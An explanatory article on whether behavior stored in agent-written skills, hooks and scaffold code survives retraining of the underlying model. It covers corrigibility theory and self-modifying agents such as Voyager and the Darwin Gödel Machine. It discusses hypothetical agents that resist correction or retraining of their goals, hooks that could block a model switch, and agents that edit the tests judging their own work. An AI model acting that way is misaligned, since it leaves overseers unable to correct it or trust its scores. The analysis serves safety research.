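# Agent-written skills, tools and scaffold code, and whether the behavior they carry survives retraining of the model

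## What an agent stores outside its model, and what retraining changes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers, first on a very large body of general text and then on narrower data or with rewards for good answers, a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training. After training stops, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

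An AI agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, opening files, running commands and searching the web with little human help. A model can't do any of this by itself, so developers build a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. Many authors call this software a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines the agent as the sum of model and harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The agent's behavior depends on both, and a developer can change either one without changing the other.

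Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Learning in Transition* that classical research on continual learning assumed the weights carry everything a system has learned. Memory files, stored skills and interaction rules now carry part of it. Retraining changes the weights (θ) but not what is stored outside them (Σ), so anyone who hopes to correct an agent by retraining its model is assuming that the fault lies in the weights.

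### One run of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what each part of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does. When a user asks it to repair a failing test, the scaffold first assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user keeps in files, the current directory, and finally the user's request.

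The weights play no part until this point, when they turn the prompt into a reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. The run ends when the model replies with a message instead of another tool call.

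The model retains nothing between passes, so Codex resends the whole history with each request. That history is also temporary, and only what the agent wrote to disk lasts. This includes the repaired code and perhaps a note on how to run the tests, a helper script or a change to the scaffold's own settings. An artifact is lasting text or code that an agent has written and that later runs read or execute.

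According to *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold in most agents controls the loop, the context and the control flow, and the model supplies only the next fragment. A self-modifying agent, of which the Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known example, can edit its own scaffold, and later runs use the edited version. *LACUNA* notes that this makes errors and attacks more dangerous. A wrong tool call or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page would otherwise spoil one action, but once model-written code shapes the scaffold, the damage can reach the program that runs every action.

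### Skills, and three forms of artifact

A skill is a stored, reusable procedure written as instructions, code or both. A skill library stores skills and has rules for adding and retrieving them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers and sorted their uses of the word "skill" into six senses. One of them covers adapters, small sets of trained numbers that attach to a model. Anyone can edit a written skill in a text editor, but adapters change only through training and work only with a compatible base model, so they belong with the weights. Li also separates skills from tools. The same Python function is a tool if someone supplies it ready-made, and a skill if the agent proposes it, tests it and revises it from experience.

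How much a new model can change an artifact's effect depends mostly on how much of that effect relies on the model.

Instructions depend most on the model. The Agent Skills *Specification*, a published file format, defines a skill as a folder containing a text file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens, and it adds the full text to the prompt when it activates the skill. The model can therefore fail to use a skill either by not activating it or by not following its instructions. *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out that completing a task doesn't prove the agent opened a skill.

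Models differ in how often they take the first step of invoking a supplied skill, and so do successive versions of one model. *SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents skills that fitted their tasks and counted the trials in which they invoked one. GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold did so in 259 of 261 trials, while Kimi K2.6 in OpenHands, a different scaffold, did so in 151. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 invoked a skill in 74.3% of trials and its successor, Opus 4.8, in 83.9%.

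*Skill-Use* (2026) ran Codex twice on each task, once with only the skill's short description in the prompt and once with its full text. The full text made models more likely to take up the skill, especially those that had often missed it, but did little to improve how well they then followed its rules. Models were also better at avoiding banned actions than at completing every required step. If this pattern holds generally, stored prohibitions should carry over to a new model more easily than stored routines.

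Code that runs only when the model calls it depends less on the model. The model determines whether to call a function, when, and with which arguments, but the function's code is the same for every caller. For example, a script that empties a folder before each build will do so under any model that runs it, and does no harm if the model never runs it. Li rates executable skills as only partly portable because the new model must be able to call the same runtime.

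Then there is code that runs without consulting the model at all. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has hooks: commands that the scaffold runs at set points, such as before every file edit. Anthropic, in its guide to them, gives the example of a script that compares the path of each edit with a list of protected files and blocks the edit on a match. Users can ask Claude to write a hook for them, so a hook can be an artifact in the full sense. The guide presents hooks as a way to make an action certain instead of leaving it to the model's choice. (Some hooks do send a question to a model, and those fall back among the dependent forms.)

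Even a plain hook depends partly on how the model behaves. A hook that watches the editing tools fires only when the model uses those tools, but Claude can also change files through shell commands. If a new model edited files through shell commands more often, the hook would miss more of its edits, even though the hook hadn't changed.

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash write code for text games, where models often lose by making illegal moves. Their designs differ in how much they rely on a model during play. In one, the code lists legal moves and the model ranks them. In another, the model proposes a move and the code checks it, asking for another if it is illegal, which removed all illegal moves in 145 games. In the most independent design, the code plays without calling a model, so retraining the model could not change its moves.

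*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect for whole scaffolds by comparing setups that leave the model more or fewer decisions. When the scaffold handled every critical step and the model filled in templates, the scores no longer differed between models.

### Retraining and model replacement

Retraining is further training that changes the weights of the same model. Model replacement puts a different model into an unchanged scaffold. Both leave the artifacts on disk, and people discussing "the new model" tend to confuse the two.

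Developers usually retrain a model to change something specific, such as a fault they have seen. If they train with the artifact in the prompt, the model may learn to ignore a bad skill or rely on a good one. Replacing the model brings in another model's habits, which nobody has trained to suit the artifact. Performance can change substantially as a result. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports that the coding agent SWE-agent with tools solved 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was retrained or replaced, because a new version number can mean either a light round of post-training or a model built from scratch.

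Keeping the scaffold unchanged when the model is replaced takes some effort. Codex accepts any model behind a compatible interface, but Bolin mentions that its default instructions are specific to each model, so switching models also changes part of the prompt. An experimenter has to keep the instructions fixed, or the comparison mixes two changes. In Claude Code, a hook can cancel a switch of model, so a hook written by the agent could in principle block the replacement itself.

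### What it means for behavior to survive

Saying that a behavior survived retraining can mean that the file is still there. This is nearly automatic, since training does not write to the agent's disk, so we learn little from it. Li observes that a skill can stay valid as a file but become wrong in use once the tools or the model around it change.

Surviving retraining can mean that the artifact still changes what the agent does. There is good reason to expect some of that effect to be lost. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes agents that mine their own failures and edit their scaffolds to prevent them, and it treats good scaffold design as specific to the model. If the next model lacks a weakness, a patch for that weakness is no longer useful. Figures in the survey of scaffolds fit this. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points.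 With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the spread was 4.4 points. The later comparison covers fewer scaffolds, which may explain part of the narrowing.

Survival can also mean that the model itself still tends toward the behavior with no artifact present. Retraining directly addresses this tendency. Asking the bare model what it would do may not measure it reliably. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a scaffold gives the model far richer inputs than a questionnaire does and turns its outputs into real actions, so answers about a hypothetical case may not match behavior in a real one. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. It is safer to run the full agent and remove only the artifact.

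### The four-cell test and the survival ratio

To tell these apart an experimenter needs the rate of the behavior in four conditions: the old model with and without the artifact, and the new model with and without it. Under each model, the rate with the artifact minus the rate without it is the artifact's effect. The survival ratio divides the new effect by the old one:

survival ratio = (new with − new without) / (old with − old without)

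A ratio of 1 means the effect has fully survived, and 0 means it has disappeared. A negative ratio means the artifact now has the opposite effect.

Suppose an agent has written itself a skill that makes it more likely to commit a fault, such as skipping a safety check, and its developer retrains the model against that fault. The table gives invented figures for the share of runs in which the fault appears, for two possible outcomes of the retraining.

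| | With artifact | Without artifact | Artifact's effect | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 20% | 40 points | |
| Retrained model, outcome A | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 1 |
| Retrained model, outcome B | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 0.125 |

In outcome A the total falls from 60% to 45%, and a developer who looked only at the working agent would report progress. All 15 points of that improvement come from the model's own tendency, which dropped from 20% to 5%, while the skill still adds 40 points. In outcome B the model's own tendency falls by the same 15 points, but the retrained model also largely stops following the skill, which lowers the total by another 35 points. The two outcomes are identical in the cells without the artifact, so a test of the model alone could not distinguish them.

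Testing two models with one artifact switched on or off is a small factorial design, in which a survival ratio of 1 means zero interaction between model and artifact. *MedicalHarness* (2026) similarly splits the variation in benchmark scores into a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction between them and the variation across repeated runs. On the two leaderboards that *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyzed, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variance in agents' ability, the scaffold for 5% to 14%, and the interaction between them for 4% to 5%. This split is reliable only where the same models have run in the same scaffolds. The figures also describe ability averaged over many systems, so they provide no assurance about a single bad skill.

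The ratio is noisy. With 100 runs in each cell, outcome A's ratio of 1 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4. The ratio is also useless when the old effect was close to zero, and it depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In outcome A, the skill made the fault three times as common under the old model and nine times as common under the new one, so its relative effect grew even though the ratio was 1.

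A low survival ratio can mean that the new model ignores the artifact, or that it would have behaved much the same way without it, and only the four separate rates show which. The game-playing code of Lou and colleagues illustrates the second case. Over 16 one-player games, the code that plays without a model earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.673 for Gemini-2.5-Flash without the code, an effect of 0.197. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scores 0.707 unaided, the effect is 0.163, a survival ratio of 0.83. The ratio is 0.13 for GPT-5.2-High, which scores 0.844 unaided, and 1.19 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, which scores 0.635. The code and its play are the same in every comparison, so the ratio changes only because the models' unaided scores differ.

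## Theory: why retraining may not correct the whole agent

The survival ratio is only worth measuring if some of an agent's behavior can survive retraining. Some people doubt this, because a developer who can retrain the model seems able to correct anything the agent does. Their view is a position in a debate about corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford University introduced the term "corrigible" for AI systems that go along with whatever their creators see as a correction. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, adds that rational agents have a default incentive to resist such corrections. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its programmers made it prefer bottle caps, it would end up with fewer stamps, so by its present preferences it does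 better to prevent the change or let the programmers believe they had made it. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises the same problem for training, where many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid the updates that would teach it the rest of the goal.

### The argument from retraining

Developers choose the training data and decide which outputs to reward, and today's models can't refuse an update to their weights. Someone impressed by this might argue that corrigibility is unnecessary:

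1. The weights fix the agent's behavior.
2. Training can change the weights in whatever way the developer needs.
3. So training can change the agent's behavior in whatever way the developer needs.
4. A developer who can do that does not need the agent's cooperation, so the agent need not be corrigible.

Even if training worked perfectly, the argument would fail for an agent with a scaffold, because its weights alone don't determine its behavior. Critics usually attack the claim about training instead. They doubt that training reliably produces the behavior developers want, or that developers can tell when it has.

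An agent's behavior can be written as f(W, C), where W is the model's weights and C is the scaffold, including every artifact the agent has stored there. Retraining replaces W with W′ but leaves C unchanged, so the behavior becomes f(W′, C). Even perfect training gives the developer full control over W but none over C.

One way to correct the agent is to train the model inside its scaffold, so that the new weights W′ compensate for whatever C contains. This can work for one agent with a fixed set of artifacts, provided the artifacts affect behavior through the model. If a hook runs without calling the model, no choice of W′ will change what the hook does.

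The repair also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A company may run one model in thousands of installations, each with skills and scripts that its own agent wrote. The developer then needs a single W′ for which f(W′, C) is acceptable for every C in use, including many that never appeared in training. Agents will also keep writing artifacts after training ends, which adds to the set of scaffolds. Training in a sample of scaffolds might generalize to the others, but it does not provide the guarantee made in the original argument.

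Even if a model accepted every update and cooperated fully with its developers, a bad script it saved last month would still be on disk. Arbital's definition of corrigibility partly covers this problem, because it requires an agent to keep the larger system corrigible when it modifies itself, builds other agents or moves part of its thinking to external systems. A skill library is a modest case of such external thinking. To meet this condition, an agent would have to let training proceed and also leave its artifacts in a state where people could find and correct them.

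### The frozen-weight ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give the most explicit model of an agent whose scaffold changes separately from its weights. They study the reverse of retraining, where W stays frozen while the agent rewrites C, and ask whether freezing the model also stabilizes the agent's behavior.

Their agent improves a piece of code in rounds. In each round it edits the current draft, and a quality score V between 0 and 1 measures the result. Suppose round t raises expected quality by at least ηₜ, a positive amount. All the gains together cannot exceed the room that was left at the start:

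η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(first draft)

If quality is scored out of 1 and the first draft scores 0.4, all later rounds together can add at most 0.6. Gains of 0.05 a round could last only twelve rounds. Under any fixed ceiling on quality, the gains must therefore shrink toward zero. An agent could keep gaining at least some fixed amount every round only if the ceiling kept rising.

The authors connect this arithmetic to scaffolds through the reachable set, meaning all the edits an agent can produce with its present weights and scaffold. They then make two assumptions:

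- **M1:** rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay the same.
- **M2:** for given weights W there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

They derive the frozen-weight ceiling from M2. An agent with fixed weights eventually levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise that limit. They also warn, based on M1, that frozen weights do not guarantee steady behavior before the agent reaches the ceiling, because a new tool can suddenly let it make edits that were out of reach.

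One example is an agent stuck on a flaky integration test, one that passes or fails unpredictably. The agent writes a small script that isolates the test, and later rounds reuse it. The script lets the agent check patches whose effects were hidden by the flakiness, so the agent's reachable set has grown although its weights have not changed. If the developer retrains the model between two of these rounds, the script remains, and the retrained model can choose to run it to check the same patches.

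The formal result is less substantial than the example. Its proof uses only M2, not M1, and M2 comes close to assuming the conclusion. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a proof checker verify the algebra, but they say that neither assumption is a theorem and that nobody has measured either. They also have no principled way to decide when the reachable set has grown, which leaves M1 without a sharp boundary. For example, writing a unit test looks like ordinary reasoning about existing code, but running it can work like gaining a new tool.

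The ceiling also disappears if the scaffold can change the weights. In SEAL, a model generates the data for its own further training, so text produced in the scaffold changes W, and W and C are no longer separate. A milder version could occur whenever developers train a new model on records of agents at work, since those records may contain the artifacts' effects.

Their data do not show whether the gains have a ceiling. They gave a coding agent four rounds on each of 55 software issues. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But solved issues can't add further gains, and the unsolved ones are harder, so the gains could shrink even without a ceiling. The amount of changed code also fell from commit to commit in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, but it fell in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools as well. People seem to make large changes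 early and smaller ones later, whether or not they use AI.

The authors proposed but did not run an experiment that could decide the matter. The experimenter would give the same model four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one in which the agent can write tools and keep them for later rounds. For each scaffold, the experimenter would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If better scaffolds let the model solve tasks it had never solved before, that would support M1. If the count stayed flat across the four, checking only the model would miss nothing on those scaffolds.

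This work also concerns capability and covers little about values. V measures code quality, so an upper bound on V does not limit how much harm an agent might do. The model is still useful for thinking about safety, because an artifact that lets an agent take more useful actions can also let it take more harmful ones. An agent that can rewrite its tests might make them easier to pass, which would raise its measured score without improving the code. Developers could miss such a change if they reassess an agent only after a training event, as company safety frameworks mostly provide.

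### Self-modification under a fixed goal

Older theory deals directly with whether an agent free to rewrite itself would keep its original goal, and so whether its rewrites would stay within what its designers wanted.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a utility function u, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life, and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows of its environment. One part of the program searches for candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

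u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the search might find later, so a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem establishes this, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can also rewrite its proof searcher and its utility function under the same rule. The original goal still governs each change, because the machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

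The rule forces the machine to pass over some real improvements, because no sufficiently rich formal system can prove every true statement, and with limited time it must pass over many more. The rule also gives no special weight to a correction because a developer wants it. If the original utility function is wrong, the machine still uses it to evaluate proposed replacements.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) drop the requirement of proof and ask which kinds of agent would choose to keep their goals. An agent in their model can replace its utility function or its policy, the rule that maps its history to its next action. How it uses this ability depends on how it evaluates the future.

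| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have after the change | Either the present or the changed one | Seeks a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The changed one | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present standard |

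A chess program that finds a bug in its text interface illustrates the difference between hedonistic and realistic agents. By typing a command, the program can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it scores its future by the new function. A realistic agent keeps the original function because it predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, and it scores that future by the function that rewards winning.

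By the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal by the original utility function u₁, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimal actions by u₁. In the proof, if an optimal policy picked a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise next, expected u₁-utility would be lower than if it kept the original policy, so it would not pick that successor. The successor it does pick must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each one after that. The agent can still make changes that leave its behavior equally good, such as a speedup.

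Goal preservation can be a problem for retraining. Everitt and colleagues write that if the designers specified u₁ wrongly and later want to change it, the agent will resist. Their theorem does not prove this, since in their model only the agent can change its utility function. The claim rests instead on the stamp collector's reasoning, by which an agent that protects its goal from its own bad edits has the same reason to protect it from its developers' edits.

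Hudson tries to remove an AI's reason to prevent updates to itself. He gives the AI the goal of maximizing its own prediction of the reward it would receive if it could prevent updates without giving anything up, and the AI pursues this goal without planning for later rewards. It should then gain nothing by actually preventing an update. Hudson reports corrigible behavior in simple grid-based simulations and in language models that were given the goal in their prompts. He also shows that such goals discourage deliberate self-modification. But saving a helper script to finish a task faster may not count as deliberate self-modification, so this protection may not cover it.

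Everitt and colleagues also assume a perfectly rational agent that knows how each action will modify it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails without perfect rationality. The paper covers four flaws, at least some of which any real agent has: sometimes choosing a worse action, having slightly wrong values, misjudging the environment, and discounting the future wrongly. Self-modification can make a flawed agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began aligned can gradually become misaligned.

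### Agents without an explicit utility function

Neither the Gödel machine's rule nor the goal-preservation theorem applies directly to current language-model agents. Such an agent has weights, a prompt and some files, and none of them contains a function that scores possible futures. It also proves nothing before it edits its scaffold. (The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows Schmidhuber's name but tests its rewrites on tasks instead of proving them useful.)

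Goal preservation becomes an empty claim if we supply the missing utility function by choosing one that fits the agent's policy. Everitt and colleagues note that, at least for an agent that cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives full marks for following that policy. An agent with a harmful habit would then "preserve its goal" by keeping the habit, and we could not use the theorem to predict whether it will.

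It is also unclear whether writing a skill counts as self-modification in their sense. They treat a standard learning algorithm as following a single policy even though its responses change with experience, because a policy takes the whole history as input. An agent that writes a skill on Monday and follows it on Tuesday could likewise be following one policy. Editing the control loop is closer to what they meant by self-modification.

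Current agents may not have the kind of goals that would make them resist retraining. A participant in *against corrigibility 1*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that today's models are corrigible because they can't pursue long-term goals and, to a lesser extent, because they lack stable values. If so, goal preservation is a danger from future systems and gives little reason to expect today's agents to defend their artifacts. The artifacts would still survive retraining, because retraining doesn't change them.

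The three-way classification is still useful as an analogy. An agent that saves a shortcut because it helps with the present task, without considering its effect on later runs, is more like the ignorant agent than the realistic one. An agent that edits the tests used to judge its own edits risks the hedonistic agent's error. A developer can guard against this error by using the old tests to judge each change to the scaffold, which follows the spirit of Schmidhuber's rule without requiring a proof. This helps only to the extent that the old tests measure the right thing.

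### Three objections

The strongest practical reply to this argument is that people can read and delete artifacts. A skill is a text file, so people can find a bad habit in it by reading, which they can't do with billions of weights. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. A developer who suspects the stored skills can remove all of them and run the retrained model in the original scaffold.

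Artifacts need not make an agent uncorrectable, because the developer can delete them. But the argument for correctability then depends on the developer cleaning up the agent's files as well as retraining the model. Deletion alone is not enough either, because a model with the old tendency may write the same skill again.

Cleaning up also requires knowing what to remove. Ren and colleagues point out that an agent may use a skill once, like an installer, to make a lasting change to its own setup. Deleting the installer would leave the change in place. Records of the original scaffold help, but they may not show what happened later. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute that lets agents write and run their own diagnostic tools. Inspect keeps the scaffold in versioned files that an auditor can list, but its standard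 description of a task does not record whether the agent's reachable set grew during the run. Deleting everything avoids the search, but it would also remove every useful skill the agent has built up, and the developer may have no access to copies on customers' machines.

Another objection is that most artifacts do nothing until a model uses them. For these artifacts, whether C has any effect still depends on W, so retraining may be enough in practice to keep them from affecting behavior.

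A retrained model may well leave a stored artifact unused, but the artifact is still there for the next model. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, invoked supplied skills more often than its predecessor did. A developer could retrain an agent, see the bad behavior stop and consider the problem solved, then see it return after an update that made the model more willing to use stored skills. Hooks and control code run without the model's involvement, so they can keep causing the behavior even if the model ignores its stored skills.

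Finally, a better model may reject a bad artifact. It might notice that a skill skips a safety check, and then ignore the skill or even repair it. This is the most hopeful of the three objections because retraining would then correct the scaffold indirectly, and the theory doesn't rule it out.

In theory, nothing guarantees that a retrained model will correct faults in the skills, tools and scaffold code it inherits. The model has to detect the fault, and it may call a stored function without ever reading the code inside. Even if it reads the code, it may miss the fault, because a script that hides a failing test can look much like one that isolates a flaky test. The model must also override the scaffold, but developers train models to follow the instructions they receive, and some models do keep faults they inherit. Better capability can even increase an artifact's effect. Bobadilla-Suarez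 and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat fixed alternatives with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. A stronger successor might likewise get more out of a harmful tool than the model that wrote it, which would give a survival ratio above 1.

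## Demonstrations: agents that build skill libraries and rewrite their own code

A retrained model can inherit only the faults that got into the agent's scaffold, so an agent that stores its own code needs a test for which pieces to keep. The test can be a benchmark score, another model's verdict or a check that the program still runs. Researchers built the agents described here to show that a system can improve while its weights stay frozen, so their tests mostly measure capability.

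### Voyager and the skill library

The pattern for skill libraries comes from Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. The game sets no goal. Players gather materials and craft them into better tools, moving from wood to stone, iron and finally diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used GPT-4 without any further training, so whatever the agent learned had to go into stored text and programs. It works in a cycle:

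1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel. Its prompt describes the agent's inventory and surroundings, lists the tasks it has completed or failed, and gives the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt includes relevant skills from the library and asks for generic, reusable code, because later programs will build on it.
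3. The program runs in the game, and any error messages go into the next prompt. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which Minecraft does not have. After seeing the error it wrote a program for a wooden axe instead.
4. A separate instance of GPT-4 looks at the agent's state and judges whether it has completed the task. If not, it suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds Voyager moves on to another task.
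5. If the checker approves, Voyager stores the program. GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts with similar meanings.
6. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines this with feedback from the game and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions lie closest.

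Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Without its skill library, its progress tended to level off in the later rounds. Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar crafting tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library and in eleven without it, so the library mainly improved speed. Each task took 18 to 21 rounds on average with the library and 26 to 36 without. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so this test changed the scaffold but not the model.

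Removing the checker cut the number of items Voyager found by 73%. But the checker makes mistakes, such as failing to recognize spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. An error like that only makes the agent try again. The opposite error, accepting a program that failed, would add it to the library, where later programs could call it. Wang and colleagues don't give a rate for either kind of error.

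Voyager's checker looks for signs that the agent has completed the task, such as a shovel in the inventory. Even when its verdict is correct, it covers only part of what the program did. A program that tore down a villager's house for the wood could pass, and Voyager would then retrieve it for similar tasks.

### Packaging skills as folders

Voyager's skills are functions for one game. The Agent Skills format applies the same idea to general work. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a short header followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for monthly sales reports, for example, might have instructions on which figures to include, a script that calculates them and a template for the layout.

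The model chooses a skill by reading the descriptions, whereas Voyager chooses by comparing embeddings. In the sales example, a new model might interpret the instructions differently, but the script would calculate the same figures.

The format specifies how to write and load a skill, but not who may add one or what evidence they need. As a result, a folder that an agent wrote after one lucky success looks much like one that an engineer tested for a month. Developers who let agents write skills have to create their own test for which ones to accept.

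### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Voyager adds programs to a library without changing the code that runs the library. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits the agent's own code. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a Python repository that calls a frozen language model. This agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The system has agents produce altered copies of themselves and keeps the working copies in an archive.

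Each iteration starts by choosing a parent from the archive. Let αᵢ be the share of benchmark tasks that agent i solves and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A high score raises the weight, and each working child lowers it. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children, while another solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.1 and about 0.047, so the system still picks the weaker agent about half as often as the stronger one. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless it reaches a perfect score, in which case it has nothing left to improve.

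Next, OpenAI's o1 model diagnoses why the parent failed a task. It reads the parent's code, the log of the attempt, the attempted solution, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. It then lists possible improvements, chooses one that should help with coding in general, and writes it up as an issue, the kind of request a programmer might receive on the code-hosting site GitHub.

The parent handles this issue like an ordinary coding task, except that it edits its own repository. The edited copy is the child. The agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while they make these edits.

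Evaluation proceeds in stages to save money. The child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, a working child then attempts 50 more. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to move on to the set of 50.

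A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of children met this standard. Benchmark scores influence which agents are selected as parents, so stronger agents leave more descendants. The line that led to the best agent includes two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents, so a rule that required improvement at each step would have ended that line.

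After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the stored changes would be familiar to a human programmer. Some let the agent view selected lines of a file or replace a single passage. Others had it make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one.

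Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the algorithm mattered by removing them. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so better agents could not improve their successors. Another discarded the archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50-task set) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
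| Full algorithm | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest agent only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress, because every later edit then had to build on any bad one. Self-improvement mattered less, since the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench when the starting agent made every edit. The full algorithm cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, against about $10,000 for each of the two main comparison versions, so some of its advantage could come from the extra spending. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the gain there was not due to chance.

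Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the winner's score, because it wins partly by happening to suit the tasks used to choose it. The winning Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was no easier for it.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, the human-filtered version that Zhang and colleagues used, was no longer a useful test, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The absolute scores therefore mean less than they seemed to in 2025. Comparisons between versions of the agent are more reliable, because every version used the same model and was tested on the same flawed benchmark. But the flawed tests could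 also misdirect the search, because an agent could gain descendants by learning to satisfy a test that rejects good code.

The diagnosis gave the system another opportunity to cheat. The o1 model saw the hidden tests, so it could in principle have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%, which memorized SWE-bench answers would not explain. (Its advantage also carried over to other models, to varying degrees.)

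### Other agents that edit their scaffolds

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built SICA, which can edit its entire codebase. All versions stay in an archive, and the best one so far always makes the next edit. "Best" depends on accuracy, cost and time:

U = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The formula caps cost at $10 and time at 300 seconds per problem, and a timeout halves the score. Within those limits, raising accuracy by ten points adds 0.05 to the score, and so does saving 60 seconds or $2, so a change that raised accuracy by ten points but took a minute longer would not change the score.

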